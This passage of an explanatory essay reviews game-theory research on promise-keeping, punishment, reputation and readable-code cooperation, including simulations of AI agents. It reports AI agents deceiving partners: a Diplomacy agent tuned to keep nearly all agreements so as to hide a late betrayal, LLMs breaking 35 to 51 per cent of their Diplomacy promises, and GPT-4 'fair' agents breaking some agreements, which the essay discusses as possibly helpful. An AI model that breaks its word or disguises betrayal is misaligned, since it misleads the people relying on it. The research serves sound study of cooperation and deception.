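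If four people each give 10 tokens in the first round, and then each give 80 per cent of the others' average contribution in the previous round, they will give 8 tokens each in the second round, 6.4 in the third and about 1.3 in the tenth, although none of them wants to exploit the others. Four promise-keepers who had agreed to give 10 tokens each would still give 10 in the tenth round, because their agreement sets a fixed amount. People also sustain their contributions for long periods when they can talk, even though nothing enforces what they say.

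### Paying to punish

A group can also stop the decline by punishing people who give too little. Fehr and Gächter (2002) let students do this in a game with the same payoffs. After seeing what everyone had contributed, a student could give up one token to take three from another member of the group. The groups changed every round, so students who punished a free rider would not benefit if that person contributed more later. Contributions rose when punishment was possible and fell when it was not. A student gained 12 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them, and the others could cancel that gain by spending four tokens between them.

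Fehr and Gächter thought that people who pay to punish in these conditions act on anger at free riders, which is close to the moralistic aggression in Trivers's account. These people are not keeping a promise or investing in a future partner.

*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* pools 187 estimates and finds that punishment increased cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations and reward by 0.51, a difference that could be due to chance. Incentives worked better when they cost something to administer, possibly because a costly penalty shows how strongly the punisher objects. Face-to-face talk had a larger effect than punishment, at 1.21 standard deviations, but that figure comes from a different set of experiments.

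Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies*, also report that the option to punish greatly reduces free riding. They found that punishment increased cooperation more in societies where people trusted each other more. If punishment simply made up for missing trust, one would expect it to have a larger effect where trust was low.

### Covenants and swords

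Punishment uses up some of what cooperation produces, so people can contribute more without ending up better off. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested agreements and punishment separately and together. The title refers to Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words. The players shared a common-pool resource, which, like a fishery, is hard to keep people out of and has less left for others whenever someone takes from it.

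Players who could talk face to face agreed on how much each should take, then returned to their terminals to decide in private. After each round, they learned only the group's total. In many rounds, everyone kept to the agreement. When players could tell from the total that someone had cheated, they scolded the unknown culprit at the next meeting. Repeated talk greatly increased the groups' earnings, although nobody could enforce the agreements.

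Other groups could not talk but could pay to fine one another. They took less from the resource, but fined so often that the cost substantially reduced what they kept. Some players apparently fined others in revenge for being fined. The best results came from groups that talked, decided to have a system of fines and designed it themselves. These groups kept about 90 per cent of the highest possible earnings after paying for the few fines they needed. Groups that chose such a system may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the system may not explain all of their success.

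A later experiment used a more realistic resource. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a computer game designed by researchers at Arizona State University and Indiana University, including Ostrom. Players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens, which grew back only if the players left some behind, according to Cognition and Culture, a research website. The researchers varied whether people could talk, pay to penalise one another, or do both. Penalties did not increase the total harvest unless people could also talk, probably because players first had to work out together how to harvest and could not learn from a fine which tokens to leave.

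Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) studied a similar question in ten Colombian villages whose people depended on local resources. In five villages, people could talk between rounds of a harvesting game. In the other five, the researchers announced a limit on harvesting, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection and a private penalty for exceeding it. People harvested more under the regulation than when they could talk. This is good evidence against weak rules imposed from outside, but stricter enforcement might have worked better than either.

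Groups that choose their own sanctions take the cost into account. In one experiment, most groups adopted a formal scheme strong enough to deter cheating when it cost 10 per cent of the potential gains from cooperation, but most preferred informal punishment when the scheme cost 40 per cent. Informal punishment, and formal penalties too weak to deter anyone, appeared to work better when the group had agreed to them by vote.

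### Reputation and punishment together

If people can refuse to help someone with a bad record, they may not need to pay to punish him. Refusing also saves them the cost of helping. We might therefore expect costly punishment to disappear wherever reputation works well.

Rockenbach and Milinski (2006) alternated two games. In one, players contributed to a public good. In the other, they could help another player after learning how that player had behaved, so a free rider risked being refused help. Some groups could also pay to punish. Players in these groups punished much less than players who had no information about reputation. They punished only free riders, and punished the worst of them more severely. When players could choose which kind of group to join, they preferred groups with both reputation and punishment, and the combination made cooperation more efficient.

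This is the clearest experimental support for the view that motives work better together. Reputation deterred most of the bad conduct at little cost, which left punishment for the few people whom the loss of help did not deter. Adding the separate effects of reputation and punishment would not have predicted this. But the players made no agreements, so the experiment cannot show whether a promise to refuse help to free riders would have worked as well as their own wish to refuse it.

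Being seen also affects people who have already talked to each other. In another version of the trust game, cooperation was about 10 per cent higher when the first player could always tell whether the second had cheated. People more prone to guilt also cooperated more. Promises, guilt and visibility therefore appear to influence people at the same time, even in a game that lasts a few minutes.

### Punishment outside the laboratory

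Critics of the punishment experiments accept that people will pay to punish when an experimenter gives them the means, but doubt that groups outside the laboratory maintain cooperation this way. Anthropologists who study small, egalitarian societies have reported gossip, ridicule and avoidance, but the critics find no good evidence that individuals there keep others in line by making serious personal sacrifices to punish them. Historical communities that shared land or water usually had institutions that coordinated punishment and kept the burden on punishers small.

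Rare punishment does not show whether punishment matters. Defenders of punishment can argue that an effective threat seldom has to be carried out, but punishment would also be rare if it were unimportant. Rockenbach and Milinski's players punished rarely, yet the option to punish still seemed to matter.

Some evidence connects behaviour in experiments with behaviour outside them. Fehr and Leibbrandt (2008) ran a public goods game with people who fished a lake in north-eastern Brazil, then measured the holes in their nets. Those who had contributed more in the game used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape and breed. This shows that the game measured a willingness to cooperate that people also act on in daily life, but the experiment did not test punishment.

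Research on irrigation in Nepal fits the critics' account better. Farmer-run systems generally kept their canals in better repair, distributed water more fairly and produced more rice than government-run ones. The farmers met every year, made their own agreements, appointed monitors and penalised people who broke the rules, so nobody had to bear the whole burden of confronting a cheat. Like Ostrom's most successful groups, they combined agreements with sanctions.

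### Promise-keepers compared with people

In a separate part of his experiment, Vanberg found that 51 per cent of deciders rolled when nobody could communicate, giving up money for a stranger to whom they had promised nothing. When partners could exchange messages and stayed together, 74 per cent rolled. But in the main experiment, 27 per cent of deciders who had promised a partner they would roll kept the money from that partner.

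An agent that always kept its promises and had no other motive would differ from people in both respects. It would always roll after promising and never otherwise. If such agents could talk before a fraction *f* of their encounters, and always agreed to cooperate when they could talk, they would cooperate in a fraction *f* of all encounters. People who behaved like Vanberg's students would cooperate in a fraction 0.51(1 − *f*) + 0.74*f*. The promise-keepers would therefore cooperate more often only if *f* were above about two-thirds. With the Amsterdam figures of 21 per cent without talk and 77 per cent with it, the threshold would be slightly less than half.

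These thresholds come from games with small stakes in which a promise refers to one clearly defined act. They would be higher if the agents sometimes overlooked a case that their agreement should have covered. The experiments are therefore consistent with the view that a disposition to keep promises reliably could outperform the human mixture of motives, but only among agents that make agreements about most of what they do.

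## Whether promise-keepers survive among promise-breakers

The comparison between promise-keepers and Vanberg's students assumed that promise-keepers deal only with one another. On an open market, some agents that say "I will cooperate" will be promise-breakers, and if breaking promises earns more, people will switch to agents that break them. In CoopEval's simulated market without mechanisms, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the one model that often cooperated, in this way.

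### How well keepers must recognise breakers

Suppose agents meet in random pairs for a single prisoner's dilemma, and every agent promises to cooperate. A share *x* of them are keepers, who cooperate with anyone who promises. The rest are breakers, who promise and then defect. A keeper averages 2*x* and a breaker 1 + 2*x*, so breakers always average one point more, which is also what a single player gains by defecting. Even if 99 per cent of agents are keepers, they average 1.98 and the breakers 2.98. If the agents that earn more become more common, the keepers disappear and the average payoff falls from 2 to 1.

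Keepers can do better if they have some power of recognition, meaning that they can tell keepers from breakers before dealing with them. Suppose a keeper detects a breaker with probability *d* and then defects. (Its promise was to cooperate if the other did, so it is not breaking its word.) Suppose also that keepers never mistake one another for breakers. The average payoffs are then

keeper: 2*x* + *d*(1 − *x*)

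breaker: 1 + 2*x*(1 − *d*)

and keepers earn more when *d*(1 + *x*) > 1.

| Chance of detecting a breaker | Share of keepers above which they do better |
|---|---|
| **0.5 or less** | They never do |
| **0.6** | 67% |
| **0.8** | 25% |
| **0.9** | 11% |
| **0.99** | 1% |

At *d* = 0.8, a population that starts with 30 per cent keepers will end up all keepers, and one that starts with 20 per cent will end up with none. A few keepers who enter a market full of breakers will therefore fail unless they recognise breakers almost perfectly or deal mostly with each other. This gives a rough figure for how "translucent" Gauthier's people would have to be.

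Keepers could catch more breakers by being more suspicious, but they would then suspect one another too. If each keeper wrongly defects against another with probability *e*, the condition becomes *d* + *x*(*d* − *e*) > 1. At *d* = 0.8, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 raises the share of keepers needed from 25 to 29 per cent, and at a rate of 0.6 keepers never win. A keeper that suspects everyone catches every breaker, but it also defects against every keeper, so it earns the same as a breaker.

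In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) used a simulation to test whether reliable cooperators make the agents around them more cooperative. Groups of five played a public goods game in which the pot grew *r*-fold, so a player who contributed a point recovered it only if *r* was at least 5. Each of 1,024 simulated people had some probability of contributing, and over 10,000 generations those who earned more left more descendants. AI agents replaced some of their neighbours.

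When the AI agents always contributed, the simulated people contributed no more than before. A generous neighbour raises your payoff by the same amount whether or not you contribute, so you have no new reason to do so. When people could decide how often the agents around them contributed, they evolved to make the agents contribute while keeping their own points. Only a third rule helped, under which each agent copied the player whose turn it was. If a fraction *ρ* of your four neighbours copy you, your contribution brings 4*ρ* others with it, and contributing pays when

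*r* ≥ 5/(1 + 4*ρ*).

If half of your neighbours copy you, *r* has to be only about 1.7.

The agents that always contributed were not quite promise-keepers, because a promise-keeper would want an agreement first. But a promise-keeper that believed every promise would treat breakers just as generously, with as little effect. The copying agents succeeded because what they did depended on what their partner did. The simulation let them match their partner perfectly, as if they knew what it was about to do. Real agents would find that difficult to know, and Hintze and Adami acknowledge that such agents would make mistakes.

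### Signals that are hard to fake

The American economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions supply some of this information. People who would feel guilty about cheating will keep a promise even when cheating would benefit them, and these feelings have outward signs, such as a blush, that people can't easily produce or suppress at will. A sign of honesty is useful only if cheats find it harder to produce than honest people do, because otherwise the cheats will copy it.

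Frank also explained why breakers would not die out. Looking closely at people takes effort, which is wasted if nearly all of them are honest. Suppose a keeper can give up 0.2 points to find out for certain whether its partner is a breaker. A keeper that checks everyone gets 1 + *x* − 0.2, and one that trusts everyone gets 2*x*, so checking is worthwhile only while breakers are more than 20 per cent of the population. When there are fewer, keepers stop checking and breakers increase until checking is worthwhile again. If there are enough keepers to begin with, the population settles at about 80 per cent keepers.

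The Amsterdam experiment gives Frank's idea limited support, since people there learned far more about their partners from promises than from looking at them.

An LLM agent doesn't blush, and it can write a sincere-sounding message as easily when it is about to defect as when it is about to cooperate. A signal that is hard for it to fake would have to be something other than its messages, and one candidate is its program.

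### Reading the other agent's program

If two programs can see each other's code before they play, the simplest strategy that uses this is to cooperate if the other program's code is identical to one's own and defect otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call such a program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Nobody can cheat it, because an identical program will do whatever it does. But adding even a comment to one copy would make cooperation fail, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. A population of such programs would split into cliques that defected against each other over trivial differences.

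A program could instead run the other's code to see what it will do. But if both try this, each must simulate the other simulating it, and so on without end.

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of whole-number arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. If FairBot finds a proof, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

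It is harder to see what two FairBots will do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. A theorem published by the logician M. H. Löb in 1955 settles the matter. If the axioms prove the statement "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", they also prove *P* itself. The argument then has five steps:

1. Let *P* be the statement that these two FairBots cooperate with each other.
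2. Suppose *P* has a proof. Then each FairBot can find a proof that the other will cooperate, so each cooperates, and *P* is true.
3. Step 2 relies only on what the FairBots' code does, so the axioms are strong enough to prove it. They therefore prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, they prove *P*.
5. Each FairBot finds this proof, and both cooperate.

The two programs don't need to have the same code, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) adds that a pair of FairBots is a Nash equilibrium. If you replaced yours with a program that defected against mine, mine would find no proof of cooperation, and you would get 1 instead of 2. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers have now checked this kind of cooperation by machine.

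FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw. Before cooperating, their improved version, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators. So these programs can cooperate reliably without any concern for each other.

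In the earlier calculation, FairBot has a *d* of 1. It does better than breakers whatever its share of the population, provided it recognises at least some of its own kind. The drawback is false alarms, because it defects against every program it can prove nothing about, even those that would cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues call their set-up artificial. The programs must exchange code with perfect reliability, and the search for a proof might take far too long. The original FairBot searches proofs of any length, though a version with a high enough limit on proof length still cooperates with itself. An LLM agent would be much harder to check, because its conduct depends on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody knows how to prove from them that it will deliver a shipment. The agent would also have to show that it was running the program it displayed.

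Simulation may be more practical than proof, and *Math for AI safety* notes that its proponents consider it more robust. The endless regress stops if each program cooperates outright one time in ten, at random, and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. Two such programs always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every program before it copies that choice. A breaker exploits such a program one time in ten, so *d* is 0.9, and keepers of this kind need to make up only 11 per cent of the population.

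None of these programs promises anything. Their readable code serves the same purpose as a promise and is better evidence, because a promise-breaker can say the same words as a promise-keeper but cannot defect while running the same code.

### Judging an agent by what it has done

Agents that can't read one another's programs can still watch one another act. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that uses conduct to work out what kind of agent it is dealing with. This agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, maximises

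own payoff + *B* × partner's payoff,

where *B* is how likely it thinks it is that the partner is a Bayesian Reciprocator too. It starts with *B* at 0.5. If Bob can pay 1 to give Alice 3, giving is worth 3*B* − 1 to him, so he gives as long as *B* is above one third. If Alice then keeps everything when it is her turn, a selfish motive is the likeliest explanation. *B* drops sharply, and Bob stops giving. But if Bob had kept everything first, Alice's refusal would tell him much less, since a reciprocator might also have refused.

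Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues put these reciprocators in a simulated population of ten with selfish agents and unconditional altruists. Every choice had different payoffs, so agents could not directly apply a fixed rule such as "repeat your partner's last move". When pairs interacted in private, reciprocators became the most common type if each pair met at least three times. With fewer meetings, selfish agents won. When partners met only once, reciprocators could still win if enough interactions were visible to everyone. They could win even when more than 20 per cent of actions were accidental, but lost once observers misperceived 7.5 per cent of what they saw. Misperception does more harm because observers form different opinions of the same agent while each assumes that the others saw what it saw.

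This simulation has no promises, but keepers could similarly use past conduct to identify breakers. A breaker's first victims would have no warning. Once it has cheated five partners, a keeper who hears of each case with probability 0.3 will have heard of at least one with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. That is enough for keepers to win if they make up a little over a fifth of the population.

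Promises can also make conduct easier to judge. Without them, observers who disagree about the reputation of an agent's partner will also disagree about whether the agent was wrong to defect. In *Words are not Wind*, Krellner and Han (2025) propose that observers judge only what agents do after both have publicly agreed to cooperate. An agent then gains a good reputation by keeping the agreement and a bad one by breaking it. If there was no agreement, nobody's reputation changes, so an agent can turn down a partner it distrusts without harming its own reputation.

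Krellner and Han simulated 100 agents with nine strategies. An agent could agree to cooperate with anyone, only with partners of good reputation, or with nobody. It could then cooperate always, never, or only under an agreement. Every agent began by refusing all agreements and defecting. Agents usually copied others who were doing better, but occasionally one switched strategy at random. Nothing enforced the agreements, and making one reduced both parties' payoffs.

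Cooperation became common almost wherever its benefit exceeded the combined cost of cooperating and of the agreement. The most successful strategy was to agree only with partners of good reputation and then keep the agreement. An agent can follow this strategy without caring about its own reputation or feeling anything about being cheated. The simulation therefore supports the view that promise-keeping can be enough, provided that agents can also check each other's reputations in public records.

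Promise-breakers still survived. Careful keepers sometimes distrusted an honest partner because of an error, so they did slightly worse than trusting keepers, who would make an agreement with anyone. As trusting keepers spread, they attracted fakers, who made agreements in order to break them. The most successful fakers also checked reputations, because a partner with a good reputation was worth cheating. Careful keepers could then drive the fakers out, and the cycle began again. Very large benefits from cooperation worsened the problem by helping trusting keepers, and then fakers, spread.

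Krellner and Han assumed that every agent observed every interaction and was never mistaken about whether an agreement existed. They leave open whether cooperation would remain stable without these conditions. Their fakers also never lied about other agents, though Krellner and Han suggest that a faker might gain by smearing honest agents, because those agents would then be left with mostly fakers as partners.

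### Making a breach expensive

Promise-keepers can withstand promise-breakers they fail to recognise if breakers must pay enough compensation. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, modelled agents that will not play without an agreement. A proposer pays to arrange the deal, perhaps by hiring someone to draw it up, and then cooperates if its partner accepts. A partner that accepts and then defects owes compensation. If the partner refuses, the two don't play, and each receives 1, the payoff for mutual defection in the paper's prisoner's dilemma.

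Proposers lose nothing to open defectors, who refuse the deal. Fakers and free-riders are a greater threat. Fakers accept the deal and then defect. Free-riders accept and cooperate, but they never propose a deal, and they defect when nobody offers them one. Han and colleagues asked when proposers would do better than each rival if proposers and that rival were equally common.

Suppose arranging a deal uses up *a* points. When two proposers meet, only one of them loses these points, so each gets 2 − *a*/2 on average. A proposer gets 2 − *a* from a free-rider, so its overall average is 2 − 3*a*/4. A free-rider gets 2 from a proposer and 1 from another free-rider, or 1.5 on average. Proposers therefore do better than free-riders only if *a* is less than two thirds of a point. The same calculation shows that proposers do better than fakers if the compensation is more than 1 + 3*a*/4. If *a* is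 0.4, the compensation must be above 1.3, or above 2.6 if victims collect it only half the time.

The compensation turns these promises into contracts, so fakers lose, as expected. The free-riders are more troubling for anyone who relies on a disposition to keep agreements, because they have that disposition and keep every agreement that somebody else arranges. If arranging agreements costs too much, free-riders replace the proposers, and everyone defects because nobody proposes an agreement. Han and colleagues found that proposers could largely solve this by insisting that partners share the cost, which raised the highest workable cost from two thirds of a point to 2 points.

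Once the compensation was high enough, raising it further made little difference. When the costs were low, punishing defectors without a prior agreement required much heavier penalties to produce as much cooperation, but when the costs were high, it worked better than unshared agreements. In later models, the cost matters less when one agreement covers many meetings, which also leaves time for apology and forgiveness. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* reports that free-riders can be useful at first. Proposers needed free-riders as allies to isolate defectors, but could become established without them if they knew who would accept a deal.

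Victims can also punish a breach themselves. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind studied this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), using the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players negotiate before each turn, then all move at once. They need allies to make progress, but the rules let them break any agreement. The researchers took agents that had learned to play without communicating and gave them a way to propose and accept joint plans for the next turn. When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not.

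The researchers then added agents that were free to break their agreements. The more sophisticated type assumed its partner would keep the agreement and chose its own best move accordingly. It won two to three times as often as the agents that always kept their word. This matches the calculation at the start of this section, but in a far more complicated game.

Two defences helped the promise-keepers. Some agents stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken an agreement with them, which greatly reduced the breakers' advantage and sometimes reversed it. Others, who also never broke agreements, made breaking one less rewarding by punishing the breaker. For the rest of the game, they chose moves that raised their own chance of winning minus the breaker's. When these punishing agents outnumbered the breakers, they won more often than the breakers did.

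Kramár and colleagues also tuned a breaker to do as well as possible against six punishing agents. It waited for a turn when a breach would gain it a lot and the others were too weak to retaliate. Under one negotiating procedure it kept 99.8 per cent of its agreements, so it would have been hard to recognise as a breaker by its conduct. When it did break an agreement, it did so on average around turn 82 of a game that lasted about 101 turns. It still won 1.7 per cent more often than the punishing agents.

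Punishment was also not fully stable, because an agent that learned from experience might leave the punishing to others. Kramár and colleagues suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents, keeping reputations or setting up something like a court might prevent this.

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) tries to detect deception in Diplomacy before it succeeds, by flagging proposals that are likely to be deceptive. Its method borrows part of CICERO, a later Diplomacy agent that plays competitively with people. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), LLMs play the game in ordinary language. A preliminary analysis found that they broke between 35 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51 per cent (Kimi K2) of their promises. These figures include promises that a model simply failed to act on, so some of the breaches may have been mistakes. In those games, a punishing agent like DeepMind's that treated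 every breach as treachery would soon have been fighting all the other players.

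## Whether imperfect honesty weakens cooperation

Suppose your neighbour has agreed to water your plants while you are away. On Tuesday she forgets. On Thursday she goes out instead, and later tells you that she came every day, a small lie that spares her some embarrassment. On Saturday she discovers that you let her plants die in June, and she stops coming in retaliation. Your plants suffer each time, but it would be foolish to respond to all three lapses in the same way.

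Most people are imperfectly honest, meaning they usually, but not always, tell the truth and keep their word. More than a quarter of the students in Vanberg's experiment broke a promise to a partner, yet human groups still cooperate. An agent that never lied might therefore be stricter than cooperation requires, or at a disadvantage with people who are less strict.

### How much people lie when nobody can check

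Economists often measure small lies by asking people to roll a die in private and paying them more for reporting a higher number. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but the average report shows how much lying there was. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 studies and found that people lie surprisingly little, though economists had assumed for decades that people would misreport private information whenever it paid. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If each spot on the die paid a dollar, honest people would average $3.50 and people who always claimed a six would get $6. People who gave up three quarters of the difference would average about $4.10.

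Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments to find out why. They concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. The wish to be honest resembles a disposition to keep promises, while the wish to seem honest is a concern for reputation, which can lead a liar to claim a five because a six would look suspicious. *The truth about lies* (2019) pools 565 experiments, including coin flips and games in which one player can mislead another. It calls earlier findings on when people are dishonest partly unclear and even contradictory, so the three-quarters figure may not hold in other settings.

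Occasional lapses do little harm if nobody retaliates. If two agents agree to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma but each defects 5 per cent of the time, each averages 1.95 points instead of 2. The loss can be ten times as large when the agents retaliate for each other's lapses.

### How one slip becomes a feud

Tit-for-tat is a simple form of direct reciprocity for repeated games. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Suppose Bill and Rose both play this way, and Bill defects once by mistake. In the next round, Rose copies his defection while he copies her cooperation. They then keep taking turns defecting, and in each round the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

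This continues until somebody slips again. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by mistake, they return to mutual cooperation. If the other player defects by mistake, both will defect until a further slip restarts the alternation. In the long run, they spend a quarter of their time cooperating together, a quarter defecting together, and a quarter in each of the two lopsided outcomes. Each therefore averages

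(2 + 3 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1.5

points a round, exactly what two players would get by tossing coins.

Making fewer mistakes only delays the breakdown of cooperation. If each player slips once in a hundred moves, the first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average. Partners who deal with each other every day will therefore run into one eventually, though those who meet only ten times usually won't. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* gives the example of hunters who share meat. One keeps his meat after a hunt because he is especially hungry, so his partner keeps hers next time, and the sharing breaks down even though both were better off with it.

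### Forgiving some of the time

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed how a small change to tit-for-tat could prevent these feuds. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the partner has cooperated. After a defection, it still cooperates with some probability *g*. The best value of *g* is the smaller of

1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*),

where *T* is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating against a defector. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both expressions equal 1/2.

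A player who forgives too readily becomes worth exploiting. Cooperating lowers your score by one point this round, whatever your partner does. A generous partner will then cooperate next round for certain, whereas if you defect, they will cooperate with probability *g*. Their cooperation is worth two points to you, so cooperating now gains you 2(1 − *g*) points next round on average. This is worthwhile if the gain is at least 1, so *g* can be no higher than 1/2. If the game may end before the next round, the expected gain is smaller and the limit is lower. When the chance of another round is 0.8, the limit is 3/8.

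A slip now does much less damage because Rose forgives Bill half the time, and if she does retaliate, he forgives her half the time. Each slip therefore leads to only one act of retaliation on average. With one mistake in a hundred moves, the two average 1.98 points a round. Even if they forgave only one defection in ten, they would average about 1.92. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, strict tit-for-tat helped cooperation spread among defectors, but more generous players later replaced it.

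Generous tit-for-tat doesn't depend on why a partner defected, so it is useful to agents that can't read one another's intentions. Two promise-keepers who had agreed to cooperate in every round would do slightly better, at 1.99, because neither would retaliate. But they would be easy to exploit, so a sensible agreement would release each side if the other broke it. A single accident could then end the agreement, so the parties would also need a way to repair it.

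### What an apology has to cost

Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, simulated 100 agents that could make such agreements. The agents played the game in the payoff table, with every payoff reduced by one point, and each round had a 0.9 probability of being followed by another. An agent could give up 0.25 points to propose that both sides cooperate in every round. If the partner accepted and either agent later defected, the defector owed 4 points to the other agent and the agreement ended. Agents sometimes defected by mistake, and less successful agents tended to copy more successful ones.

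The most successful agents proposed agreements, cooperated while the agreements lasted, and defected in every round after a breach. They did better than agents that returned to tit-for-tat or stopped playing after a breach. The threat of revenge increased cooperation overall, but agents also punished accidental breaches. When one move in ten was a mistake, two agents that both meant to cooperate had a 19 per cent chance of breaking their agreement in any round.

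Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let an agent that had defected keep the agreement going by giving its partner points as an apology. Apologies worked best when they were larger than the 1 point an agent saves by not cooperating, but smaller than the 4-point penalty. If an apology is only half a point, an agent can defect and apologise in every round and still come out half a point ahead. In the simulation, agents that did this took over the population, and cooperation fell below the level that revenge alone had produced. The upper limit was less sharp, since with one mistake in ten moves, apologising remained the best strategy until an apology reached about 7 points.

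When the agents could choose how much to offer and how much to demand, those that demanded more than they would offer always did badly. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also cite experiments in which people forgave more readily when the offender had given up more to apologize.

This kind of apology is close to a contract. When a lone defector pays the partner 1.5 points, the payoffs change exactly as they did under the contract with the same payment, and agents that don't apologise also face an enforced penalty. The result is therefore weaker evidence about promises that nobody enforces. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* reports that apologies are uncommon between agents that have made no commitment to each other, especially when apologising is costly.

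An LLM agent gives up almost nothing by apologizing, so its words alone make a weak apology. According to *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, an apology can also work if it is impossible to fake. An agent that never lied could offer such an apology just by explaining that it had made a mistake, as long as its partner knew it never lied.

### Agents that sometimes broke their promises

*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) suggests that occasional breaches may even be part of a way of behaving that makes people more cooperative. The paper studies the "machine penalty", people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people.

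In an experiment whose plan was published in advance, 1,152 students in three Chinese cities each played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money, with a new partner every time. Before each choice, both partners sent two messages. Mutual cooperation paid 70 points each and mutual defection 40. If only one player defected, that player got 80 and the other got 10. Defecting therefore earned a player 10 points more than cooperating if the partner cooperated and 30 more if the partner defected, so the fear of being cheated was a stronger reason to defect than the hope of cheating.

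Some students played with one another, and the rest played with GPT-4 agents. Wang and colleagues gave each agent one of three personas. They told the cooperative agent to care about its own payoff and its partner's payoff and feelings, and the selfish agent to care only about its own payoff. They told the fair agent to maximise its own payoff and also care about fairness, but to put its own feelings and benefits somewhat ahead of its partner's. They did not tell any agent to keep or break agreements.

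The table below shows the results for the half of the students who knew whether their partners were people or machines. The last column compares people's overall cooperation rate with their rate when their partners were human.

| Partner | Pairs that agreed to cooperate | People who then broke the agreement | Agents that then broke it | People's cooperation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
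| **Human** | 75.5% | 45.2% | – | – |
| **Fair agent** | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% | 3.8 lower |
| **Cooperative agent** | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0.0% | 16.9 lower |
| **Selfish agent** | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% | 26.5 lower |

Only the fair agents drew about as much cooperation as human partners, and the 3.8-point gap between the two could easily be chance. Based on the first two columns of figures, people agreed to cooperate and then did so in about 41 per cent of rounds with other people, 38 per cent with fair agents, 26 per cent with cooperative agents and 17 per cent with selfish ones.

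People were less honest with the fair agents than with one another. They broke 57 per cent of their agreements with fair agents and 45 per cent of those with people. The fair agents made up for this by reaching more agreements.

The results for the cooperative agents are the hardest to reconcile with the case for strict promise-keeping. These agents kept every agreement, and people knew they were reliable, rating their trustworthiness at 2.4 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.5 for fair agents and −0.6 for other people. Yet in two thirds of the rounds in which people agreed to cooperate with these agents, they cheated them.

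Wang and colleagues also offered a bonus for guessing how often other participants cooperated. The average guess was 54 per cent among people who played with fair agents, 39 per cent with cooperative agents and 37 per cent with human partners. These guesses predicted people's own cooperation better than any of their opinions about their partners did. With agents, perceived intelligence and fairness also mattered, but perceived trustworthiness made no clear difference.

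### Whether the broken promises helped

Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to the data from all three kinds of agent and found that people cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises. By their formula, people would cooperate about 32 per cent of the time with an agent that never broke a promise, 38 per cent with one that broke 18 per cent of its promises, and 17 per cent with one that broke all of them. The rise from 32 to 38 per cent is small, and it comes largely from comparing cooperative agents, which never broke a promise, with fair agents, which sometimes did. The two kinds of agent also differed in their instructions, their messages and how much they cared about their own payoffs, and any of these differences could have affected people's cooperation.

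The groups of students also differed. Among students who knew what they were playing with, those who played with a fair agent were all in Xi'an, and the rest were all in Kunming. In one of the two fair-agent sessions, the students' average age was 25 and 78 per cent were women. In the Kunming sessions, the average age was between 20 and 22, and between 46 and 64 per cent were women.

The other half of the students knew only that their partners might be people or machines. In that half, the group with human partners and the group with fair agents were both in Xi'an. The fair agents broke 12.6 per cent of their agreements, and students again cooperated with them about as much as with human partners. But students cooperated only 4 percentage points more with fair agents than with cooperative ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that fair agents did better than perfectly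 reliable ones therefore comes mainly from a comparison between two cities.

Even if the advantage is real, people may have been responding to conditional cooperation, which is common among people. Wang and colleagues lean towards this explanation, describing the fair agents as willing to cooperate but ready to stop when others don't. Human experts who read the agents' reasoning attributed most of the fair agents' breaches to a fear of being cheated or a dislike of unequal outcomes, and few to a plan to exploit the partner. In simulations between agents, the fair ones cooperated less with selfish agents than with cooperative or fair ones. People may see an agent that cooperates with everyone as a tool to use, and may cheat it without the guilt they would feel about cheating a partner.

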